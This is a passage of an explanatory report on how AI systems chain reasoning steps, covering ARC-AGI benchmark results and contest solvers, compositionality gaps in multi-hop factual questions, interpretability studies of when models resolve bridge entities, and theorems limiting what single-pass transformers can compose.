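People can still solve the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) states that at least two people solved each evaluation task within two attempts. They needed no prior training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest.

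### The argument for a cliff

In a March 2026 survey of 82 approaches to ARC, Vahdati and colleagues report that scores fall by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, whatever method a system uses. They call this drop a "performance cliff" and estimate that the puzzles require an average of 1.3 chained steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. Because neural networks, program searches and hybrids all do worse on the second version, the researchers conclude that these systems share a basic weakness in combining operations.

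Their explanation is that the number of possible rules grows too fast. A solver that tries every ordered sequence of d operations from a set of n has nᵈ candidates to check. With 100 operations, there are 100 one-step rules, 10,000 two-step rules and a million three-step rules.

Even the simplest kind of rule that Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated for training in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* allows 129,600 programs. It picks one object in a grid (50 ways), alters its shape (48 ways) and draws the result (27 ways), with two definitions of which cells count as touching (50 × 48 × 27 × 2 = 129,600).

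Vahdati and colleagues think people avoid the problem by breaking a task into parts. If a solver can check each step separately, it needs at most 300 tries to find three steps among 100 operations, instead of up to a million. They argue that no current system has an explicit mechanism for breaking tasks down this way.

The search argument is about finding a rule, not about applying its steps in sequence. A solver that already knows a three-step rule has only three operations to carry out, however many other rules it could have considered.

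### What the survey's own scores show

The survey's scores vary far more than a factor of 2.5 to 3 would imply. The table includes four commercial models and three research systems. Berman's system repeatedly revises instructions written in plain English, Pang's builds a library of programs, and Wang's is a hierarchical neural network. The last column depends on the assumptions that errors compound and that the averages of 1.3 and 2.7 steps are right.

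| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fell by a factor of | Compounding predicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 68.8% | 1.4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.7% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Berman | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7 | 62% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3.0 | 58% |
| Wang | 40.3% | 5% | 8.1 | 15% |
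| Average individual person | 76% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |

Accuracy falls by a factor of 2.5 to 3 for only three of these solvers. Elsewhere in the survey, Vahdati and colleagues acknowledge that the cliff depends on scale and that frontier models are narrowing the gap. They report that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 at $77 per task in 2025, and 84.6% at under $14 per task by February 2026. Such a large improvement within months makes it unlikely that the cliff reflects a fundamental limit.

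However, a small fall can still be steeper than compounding predicts. If S₁ = p^1.3 is the score on ARC-AGI-1, the score on ARC-AGI-2 should be

S₂ = p^2.7 = S₁^(2.7/1.3) ≈ S₁^2.08.

For GPT-5.2 Pro, the predicted score is 0.905^2.08, or about 81%, but it scored 54.2%. Every AI system in the table scored lower than predicted. For compounding alone to explain their scores, ARC-AGI-2 tasks would have to be three to seven times as deep as ARC-AGI-1 tasks, instead of about twice as deep. If depth were the only difference between the two sets of tasks, this would count as a cliff by the test used for other tasks.

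It wasn't. Vahdati and colleagues call the comparison a "controlled variation" in which the only systematic difference is the number of operations, but this contradicts their own list of changes. A task with a symbol to interpret or a context-dependent rule can be harder without being any deeper. The designers also made the tasks resist brute-force search, so solvers that rely on search would do worse even at the same depth. And ARC-AGI-1 had been public for over five years when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, which gave developers much more time to adapt their systems to it. (The organisers kept a set of test tasks hidden, but those tasks resemble the public ones.)

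The two averages are also uncertain, because the survey cites no source beside them and the depth of a task depends on which operations count as single steps. The example above takes two steps if "let every cell fall" counts as one operation, but many more if each operation can only move one cell by one row.

Average people scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, close to the 57% that compounding predicts, but this is probably a coincidence. The survey also reports that about 75% of the people who attempted an ARC-AGI-2 task solved it. Both figures could be right if the 60% counts skipped tasks as failures. Then people who attempted a task did almost as well on the second version as on the first. The survey's charts use a human baseline of 100%, which means only that at least one person solved each task. Gemini 3 Deep Think and Claude Opus 4.6 already scored higher than the average person on ARC-AGI-2,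 at least by the 60% figure.

The costs also count against the search explanation. With 100 possible operations per step, going from 1.3 to 2.7 steps multiplies the number of candidate rules by 100^1.4, or about 630. Claude Opus 4.6 spent $3.64 per task on ARC-AGI-2, roughly twice the $1.88 it spent on ARC-AGI-1. If a blind search could barely cover all the candidate rules for ARC-AGI-1, doubling its budget would let it cover about 0.3% of those for ARC-AGI-2. Claude solved 68.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so it must have had a much better way of finding promising rules than blind search.

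Even a program without a neural network can narrow the search considerably. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that uses simple pattern detectors to decide which rules to try. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks with about 30 seconds of processor time per task. That score is low, but combining the program with the 2025 contest winner gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two evidently solve partly different tasks.

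### Varying only the number of operations

A better test of depth keeps the operations the same and changes only how many apply in sequence. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) does this with thirty grid operations, including rotations, recolourings and a "gravity" operation.

The task was split between two small neural networks. The first received a few worked examples of a rule and sent a message of eight symbols, each from an alphabet of 32 with no meanings fixed in advance. The second received only the message and a new grid, and had to produce the output. Training covered single operations, pairs and triples, and the final test used triples not used in training.

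In the most successful version, the second network's errors also helped to train the first. That pair of networks got 72.3% of single operations exactly right but only 19.1% of new triples. If errors simply compounded, accuracy on triples would be 72.3% cubed, or 38%. When the first network could send unrestricted numbers instead of symbols, accuracy was 63.8% on single operations and 19.2% on new triples, compared with the 26% expected from compounding. So accuracy fell faster than compounding predicts in both cases, and the limited alphabet wasn't the main reason.

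This still doesn't isolate the difficulty of applying three operations in a row. The first network also had to infer a three-step rule from examples, which is harder than inferring a single operation. The triples were also new to the networks, which had practised the single operations. A cleaner comparison would give the second network a correct description of each rule and test it on familiar and unfamiliar triples separately.

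Capone's check for new rules matters for other experiments of this kind, because an experimenter who skipped it could easily mistake familiar transformations for compositional generalisation. A pair of operations that was missing from training may have the same effect as a single operation that was included, as when two quarter turns make a half turn. The grids were also rotated, reflected and recoloured during training, which created more matches. Only six of the 212 pairs that Capone had held back for testing computed a transformation that was absent from training, compared with 100 of 300 triples.

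The order of training also had a large effect. When the first network learned only from whether the second succeeded, the networks reached 15.8% accuracy on new triples after training on single operations, then pairs, then triples. They reached 2.3% when all three were mixed from the start, because the first network ended up sending nearly the same message for every rule. Both cases used the same operations and depth, so a low score at depth three can come from a failure in training.

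### The 2026 contest

Vahdati and colleagues gave particular weight to the yearly contest run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzles. Contestants get little computing power, so it is harder for them to make up for poor reasoning with a huge number of attempts. The 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at about $0.20 per task. Vahdati and colleagues took the gap between this score and those of the commercial models as a sign that spending on computation explained much of the recent progress.

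ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the 2026 target as 85% within the contest's computing limits. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning solvers are open source and can run offline.

This result removes the survey's strongest remaining evidence for a fundamental barrier. The solver scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, so its accuracy would have dropped by less than nine percentage points even if it had solved every ARC-AGI-1 task. Accuracy therefore needn't collapse when tasks go from one or two steps to about three, even on a small computing budget. The result doesn't show that the solver can handle chains of any length, because typical ARC-AGI-2 tasks have only a few steps.

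### How contest solvers find and apply a rule

Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation but gives little detail about the winning programs. Nguyen and Trinh describe how earlier winners worked and how they built their own solvers for the same hardware. Their best solver scored 56.67% on a separate set of hidden tasks, well below Chen's score on the private set, so their methods may differ from those of the 2026 winners.

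The hardware limits affect how every solver is designed. A solver has twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics chips, without internet access, to attempt 240 hidden tasks. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters can generate about 21 million tokens in that time, or roughly 62,000 for each test grid, which is enough for one long attempt but not two.

NVARC and the ARChitects, who won the top prize in 2024, used language models that write out the answer grid directly. The ARChitects' method, which NVARC largely followed, has four stages:

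- Before the contest, developers train the model on many grid tasks, including artificial ones.
- For each new task, the solver trains the model again on that task's own examples. One common exercise hides an example's output and has the model predict it from the remaining pairs.
- The model builds several candidate grids cell by cell and abandons any that become too unlikely.
- The solver rotates or reflects the task and checks how likely each candidate still looks. A correct answer should remain likely from every angle.

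The second stage, test-time training, changes the model's parameters to suit one puzzle, so the model may learn a two-step rule as a single operation with a depth of one. In the falling-cells example, it could learn what finished grids look like without representing the grid between the two steps.

Training on composed rules didn't help much. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules and added them to the training of NVARC's model. Training on 1,920 real tasks alone raised the model's average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. With all the artificial tasks added, it scored 28.61%. But the artificial grids differed from the real ones. For example, they were about twice as large, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that training on combined operations is useless.

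In Nguyen and Trinh's other approach, a reasoning model gives its answer and then writes a Python program for the rule, which the solver runs on the examples. If the program reproduces all of them, its output for the test grid becomes a second answer. This answer is usually right, but it can be wrong because two different rules may fit every example and still give different outputs for the test grid.

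This approach raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from the procedure around the model rather than from extra training. When the model reached its token limit, the solver forced an answer, which was rarely right. ARC Prize had tested the same base model without the twelve-hour limit and also found that it scored higher with more reasoning, with 42.4% at a very high effort setting and 22.8% at a low one. A low score under contest conditions can therefore mean that the model had not finished searching for the rule.

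The 56.67% score came from a larger model with a tool for checking programs. Nguyen and Trinh removed many of the model's least useful components to fit it on the chips, which also freed memory for working on more tasks at once. When a program written by the model produces the final grid, the computer chains the rules together, as it did with the programs for Tower of Hanoi, so the score mainly reflects how well the model discovers and describes a rule.

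### What a model remembers between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games without instructions, and its score compares how many actions a system and a person need. This score isn't comparable with the share of static puzzles solved, so it can't be used to extend a curve of accuracy against depth. Vahdati and colleagues nevertheless treat ARC-AGI-3 as a third drop in accuracy, since the best system in an early preview scored about 13%.

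Scores on the games can depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so before each move the model had to work out the game again from its past actions and some short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

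GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and compressed the older history instead of deleting it. The model also used about one sixth as many output tokens, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives the scores. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

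ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard one lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

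| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The effect of the harness also depended on how much a model reasoned. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $48,000, because the model could reuse its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again.

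A test harness that discards a model's reasoning between moves can make the model look bad at chaining rules. Suppose a model works out a game's rules correctly 97% of the time and then plays without mistakes. If the harness keeps its reasoning, the model works out the rules once and completes a 40-move game 97% of the time. If the harness discards the reasoning, the model has to work out the rules before every move, and the chance of getting them right all 40 times is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. Real games are more forgiving, because a player can often recover from a bad move. The model has the same ability in both cases, but the second harness gives it 39 more chances to make a mistake.

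The adapter both preserves the model's reasoning and compresses its history, so these scores can't show how much each change contributes to the gain. A model may not need its private reasoning back if it can consult a good enough record. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the 2026 contest's paper track with a system that records everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code.

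## Combining facts without written reasoning

A model that answers without writing out its reasoning must do every step internally, even in a two-step chain. Researchers mostly study this with factual questions. A model may correctly state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was Lennon's wife, yet give the wrong name when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

### The compositionality gap

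That question has two hops, from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the question. If f gives the performer of a song and g gives a person's spouse, the answer is g(f("Imagine")), a chain of two rules.

To measure the compositionality gap, an experimenter asks a model who performed "Imagine", who John Lennon's spouse was, and then the full question, who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was. The gap is the share of full questions that the model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right. If the model gets both parts right for 60 out of 100 questions, and gets 36 of those 60 full questions right, the gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions don't count, because a missing fact could explain a wrong answer.

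Compounding alone can produce a gap if a model's knowledge is unreliable. Suppose a model recalls each fact on 90% of attempts. Even after it has answered both parts correctly, it has to recall both facts again for the full question, and it will miss at least one of them 19% of the time. If the model always recalls both facts, compounding produces no gap. A large gap when the facts are reliable therefore means that accuracy drops sharply even on the shortest possible chain, which has only two facts.

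### Model size and the gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in their 2022 paper, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested GPT-3 family models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. A typical question requires the model to link a celebrity to a country or year, then link that country or year to a currency or Nobel laureate. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models answered more of the single-hop questions, but the gap didn't shrink because accuracy on the full questions improved more slowly.

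Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask. The model writes a follow-up question ("Who performed Imagine?"), answers it, writes the next one ("Who was John Lennon's spouse?"), and continues until it can answer the original question. Self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three sets of multi-hop questions.

Among later models, larger ones have a smaller gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) compared many models on four tasks with 100 examples each. In one, the model has to name the capital of the country that a national park is in. In another, it has to translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish.

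| Models compared | Gap of the first | Gap of the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped steadily less, and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion. The two reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens on each question, so their scores show how much of the gap remains when a model can write out its reasoning.

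These gaps probably overstate the difficulty of combining facts, because the standard prompt didn't include the rules. It contained ten examples, such as "bogus" followed by "auténtico", and then a new word. A model that could find opposites and translate might still fail to infer that the task required both. o4-mini's advantage may also come partly from being able to work out the task before answering.

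Knowing more of the parts didn't help much either. Across the full set of 18 tasks, the share of examples where the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 knew every part did not correlate with the share where it also got the combination right. Its gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task.

### Ruling out shaky knowledge

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate failures to combine facts from unreliable recall. The researchers count a question only if the model answers correctly about each fact, however they phrase the question, and answers each sub-question correctly on its own. The facts are dates of historical events, and the simplest full questions ask which of two events came first.

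Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were about equally reliable on single facts (88% to 90%) but differed widely in combining them. Qwen3-8B got none of its 17 two-event questions wrong, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 12% of 25 wrong, and DeepHermes-3 got 47% of 19 wrong. The samples are small, but the difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The usual way of measuring the gap checks each sub-question only once. Adding the stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed, but lowered the measured failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable recall therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap in these models. Yu and colleagues also attributed 28% of the 251 failures they reviewed to the format or the scoring.

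Failures became more common as questions involved more facts. Qwen2.5 got 12% of questions wrong with two facts, 70% with four and 81% with eight. Yu and colleagues call the number of facts "depth", but this differs from chain depth as used here. To put four events in order, a model can recall the four dates independently and then compare them, so most of the extra work is parallel. Error rates also varied widely by question type. With four facts, Qwen3 got 93% of ranking questions wrong, but only 38% of those asking which events came after a given one.

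The prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning, so this is not strictly a test of one-pass answering. When the researchers let Qwen3 reason at length, it corrected 23 of 32 failures, and its failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts (29% with four, 19% with six and 23% with eight). Most of these failures therefore came from too little room to reason, not from a lasting inability to combine the facts.

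Supplying the facts in the prompt didn't make the problem go away. On invented family trees, maps and numbers, Qwen2.5 answered every sub-question correctly in 36 cases and still got 28 of the full questions wrong, going by the results for each task. (The paper gives the total as 88.9%, but 28 out of 36 is 78%.)

### Two, three and four hops

The models in those tests are small or date from 2025 or earlier. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested stronger models in January 2026 and found that they did considerably better. A typical question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The model had to answer immediately, and any text before the answer counted as an error.

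| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always picking the most common answer would score under 5%.

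The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but each extra token gives the network another position to compute at before it answers. The filler doesn't add layers, and the model can't use it to write down an intermediate result. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so the facts themselves were not the obstacle. If single-hop errors simply compounded, accuracy would be about 99% at both two and three hops. Without written reasoning, accuracy is far lower than that as soon as there is a second hop.

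After that, the decline is more regular. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with filler fell from 60% at two hops to 34% at three, so the third hop multiplied accuracy by 0.57. If Gemini is also nearly perfect on single hops, the second hop multiplied it by about 0.6. Another factor of 0.57 would leave 19% at four hops, but actual accuracy was well below that, near chance. This looks like a second sharp drop, although the four-hop questions also draw on a different mix of facts. A network with a fixed number of layers must fail beyond some number of hops, as theorists have proved for certain tasks.

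In a related pair of tests, models were much less accurate when the question added a sequential step. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86% when asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. A model can look up both numbers in parallel. When the question instead asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires another lookup after the addition, accuracy dropped to 36% for Gemini and 7% for Opus.

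Models chain lookups from text more easily than lookups from memory. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of the facts for every hop and repeated the problem, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the tables, the task required only matching strings in the prompt.

Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service might still have hidden some reasoning, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance result at four hops supports that judgement, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too. Models improved a lot in the under three years between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the limit at four hops may not hold for the models of late 2026.

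### Right answers by shortcut

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and many documents mention both her and the United States, so the model could answer correctly without working out the year. It could also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

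In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to block both shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting person or place never appeared in the same document as the answer. They then removed any question that a model could still answer with that person or place deleted. Among questions whose component facts it knew, GPT-4o answered 7.6% correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. Without written reasoning, models scored about three times as high on a comparison set that was not filtered this way.

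The 7.6% mostly reflects questions with a year as the bridge, though, since they make up 6,975 of the 7,232. GPT-4o answered 5.7% of those correctly. It answered 84.5% correctly when the bridge was a country, but that result rests on at most 166 questions. Yang and colleagues suspect that models see facts about countries together more often in training. The same model can have a gap of 15% or 94% depending on which facts the experimenter chooses.

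The same check casts doubt on the original measurements. For 85% of the celebrity questions from Press and colleagues, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in a single public training corpus. GPT-3 may not have used the shortcut in all those cases, but any question it answered correctly that way would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Using invented facts excludes shortcuts more reliably. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could reason in writing but no better than chance if they couldn't, even though their training included worked examples of two-hop questions about other fictional people.

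Llama 3 8B did, however, do better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also succeeded about 20% of the time when the first fact was invented and the second was real, as in a question about who created a fictional person's favourite programming language. Since the person didn't exist before the experiment, no shortcut could have linked them to the answer. The model can therefore combine facts in one pass, but it does so far less often than its recall of the separate facts would allow. It recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and multiplying these rates predicts roughly 64% success.

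A model that fails the first sub-question but answers the full question correctly isn't always taking a shortcut. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B two documents, one for each hop, and kept only questions that the model couldn't answer without both. When the question and both documents were in English, 7% of the cases where it got the full question right were ones where it failed only the first sub-question. With a Chinese question and documents in mixed languages, the figure was 33%. The first document still contributed to the answer in these cases, and adding documents on similar topics made accuracy drop sharply. The model evidently used the information linking the documents, even though it couldn't state it when asked.

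### When the first hop comes too late

To see why combining facts fails, researchers have looked at what a network represents at each layer. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token and updates it layer by layer. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six open models as they completed phrases like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and found a typical sequence:

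- In the early layers, the vector at the word "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
- In the middle layers, attention carries information from that position to the last word of the prompt.
- In the later layers, the vector at the last word comes to represent Yoko Ono.

They read the vectors with a method called Patchscopes, which copies a vector out of the network and inserts it into a second prompt. That prompt lists names followed by short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the vector must have represented him. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer at layer 17.

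This order suggests how a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. A network stores facts in particular layers, and during a pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Suppose layers 10 to 15 can supply the name of Lennon's wife. They can still do so if the network has identified Lennon by layer 8. But if it doesn't identify him until layer 18, those layers have already run, and the later ones may not store the fact.

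Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching. They ran a question that the model had got wrong, copied a vector from a later layer, and ran the question again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer in the same position. This gave the model more layers in which to process the result of the first hop. At least one such insertion produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The model could still answer all the questions that it had originally got right.

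This is good evidence that timing causes many failures, but the percentages are upper estimates. A question counted as fixed if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer network has 496 such pairs, some of which could produce the right answer by luck. The direct evidence on timing is also mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared on average at layer 12 in failures and layer 9 in successes. But it appeared later in failures in only four of the six models, sometimes by less than a layer, and slightly earlier in the other two.

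### Does the network go hop by hop?

On longer questions, the bridge entity doesn't always become readable before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable first, as Biran and colleagues had found. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity didn't appear at the subject of the question until layer 5.6. A network that strictly finished each hop before starting the next couldn't produce this order.

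Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, including some from later hops, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. The answer that appears early would then be a rough guess. Disturbing the early layers at the last few words hurt GPT-J's performance more than disturbing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In the stronger Llama 3, the subject mattered much more. So mainly weaker models seem to rely on the early guess, which may be the same thing as a shortcut. However, the study covers only two small models, and vectors from early layers are hard to interpret reliably.

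On some tasks, models show no trace of an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one in Llama 3 3B by converting each layer's vector into the words it made most likely. The English word "authentic" appeared along the way when the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", but the director's name did not appear when it went from a film to the director's year of birth. This difference had little to do with accuracy. It depended much more on whether a single fixed shift could take the model's internal representation of the inputs to that of the answers. Where one could, the model tended to go straight to the answer, as if it were applying one rule instead of two.

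In this report's terms, such a model has merged two rules into one, leaving a chain of depth one. This shortcut works well for combinations that appeared often in training but doesn't help with new ones. The same network can also contain real two-step circuits. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that traced two-hop answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both.

### An answer in the wrong form

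Timing does not seem to be the whole problem, because accuracy without written reasoning stayed at chance even when the facts were stored in the right order. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 8B on their fictional first-hop facts while changing only layers 0 to 12, and on the second-hop facts while changing only layers 12 to 24, so that the first lookup could always finish before the second began. They also point out that facts scattered at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so if order were the only obstacle, accuracy should have been near 50% even without this training.

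The test is imperfect because training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts. Also, back-patching worked on real facts, which a model may store differently from facts it learned through brief fine-tuning. Still, timing alone doesn't easily explain the result.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity is represented in a form that the next lookup can't use. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it starts from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. Training on separate facts doesn't force these two representations to match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in a small transformer, whose upper layers had learned to turn the result of a lookup into an output but not to use it to look up another fact.

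The two explanations are compatible, and back-patching can't be used to distinguish them, because it both gives the network more layers and lets it use an output as an input. Writing the bridge entity down does both more reliably. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the name enters at the first layer in the form the network learned to use for lookups, and every layer can process it.

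## What has been proved about transformers and composition

Theorists have proved limits on how much sequential work a transformer can do in a single pass, and have shown how written reasoning lifts them. The limits hold for every setting of the network's weights, so training cannot overcome them. A network may also fail to learn something that the theorems allow.

### Layers, heads and precision

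The theorems describe a transformer mainly by its number of layers L, the number of attention heads H in each layer, and the precision of its numbers. If each head works with d numbers of p bits each, a position takes in roughly H × d × p bits per layer from the rest of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) calls this product the width. Theorists usually let p grow with the logarithm of the prompt length n, which gives the network just enough precision to number its positions.

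Each position in a transformer layer can use only what the layer below has already computed, so information moves at most L steps in one pass through L layers, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task*. A longer prompt adds positions, which are processed in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. This alone doesn't limit an 80-layer network to 80 rules, because one layer can sometimes apply several rules.

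### One layer and two lookups

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered prompts that list everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and end with a question such as what John's mother does for a living. If g gives a person's mother and f gives a person's profession, the answer is f(g(John)). They proved that a single layer can't answer all such questions about n people if

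H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is 198,144, so the theorem applies to lists of about 14,350 people or more.

The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Faye knows f, which gives each person's profession, and Grace knows g, which gives each person's mother. Xavier has to give the answer. All three know the question is about John. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question depends on Helen's profession, so her message has to cover everyone's. There are nⁿ possible functions f, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two functions produce the same message, and Xavier will sometimes give the wrong answer.

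An attention layer has the same bottleneck. For each head, the result at the question's position is a fraction,

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′),

where F and F′ come from the tokens that describe f, G and G′ from those that describe g, and X and X′ from the question. F consists of d numbers and F′ is a single number, so the whole list of professions contributes only H(d + 1)p bits. If the layer could always answer correctly, Faye could send Xavier those few bits and beat the limit.

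The guaranteed minimum error rate is modest. If the layer falls R bits short of n log₂ n, it gets at least a fraction R/(3n log₂ n) of questions wrong, averaged over all possible functions. In the example, this minimum is 18% for 28,700 people, and it never exceeds one third, however long the lists become.

Peng and colleagues note that the theorem's argument also applies without composition, to a single lookup such as a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. The information about whose birthplace to look up must first reach that token. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) similarly shows that one small layer can't always find the node that a given node points to if the graph has many arrows.

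Strengthening attention helps only a little. Strassen attention, which relates three positions at a time instead of two, can compose two functions in one layer of constant size, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). But *Poly-attention* (2026) proves that Strassen attention needs nearly n heads to compose three functions. Another option is to put a single attention layer between recurrent layers, which read the text in order and update a memory. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that the size of such a network must still grow at least as fast as √n, but nobody knows whether that is enough.

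Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold for transformers with more than one layer. Deployed language models have dozens of layers, so the result can't explain why models such as GPT-4o have a compositionality gap.

### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the argument to any fixed number of layers. Their theorem covers decoders, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, in which a position can read only earlier text. The prompt contains L tables. The solver looks up a value in one table, uses it to look up a value in the next, and so on. From the second lookup onwards, each one also needs a number from the query, which comes at the very end of the prompt. An L-layer decoder can't do this reliably if

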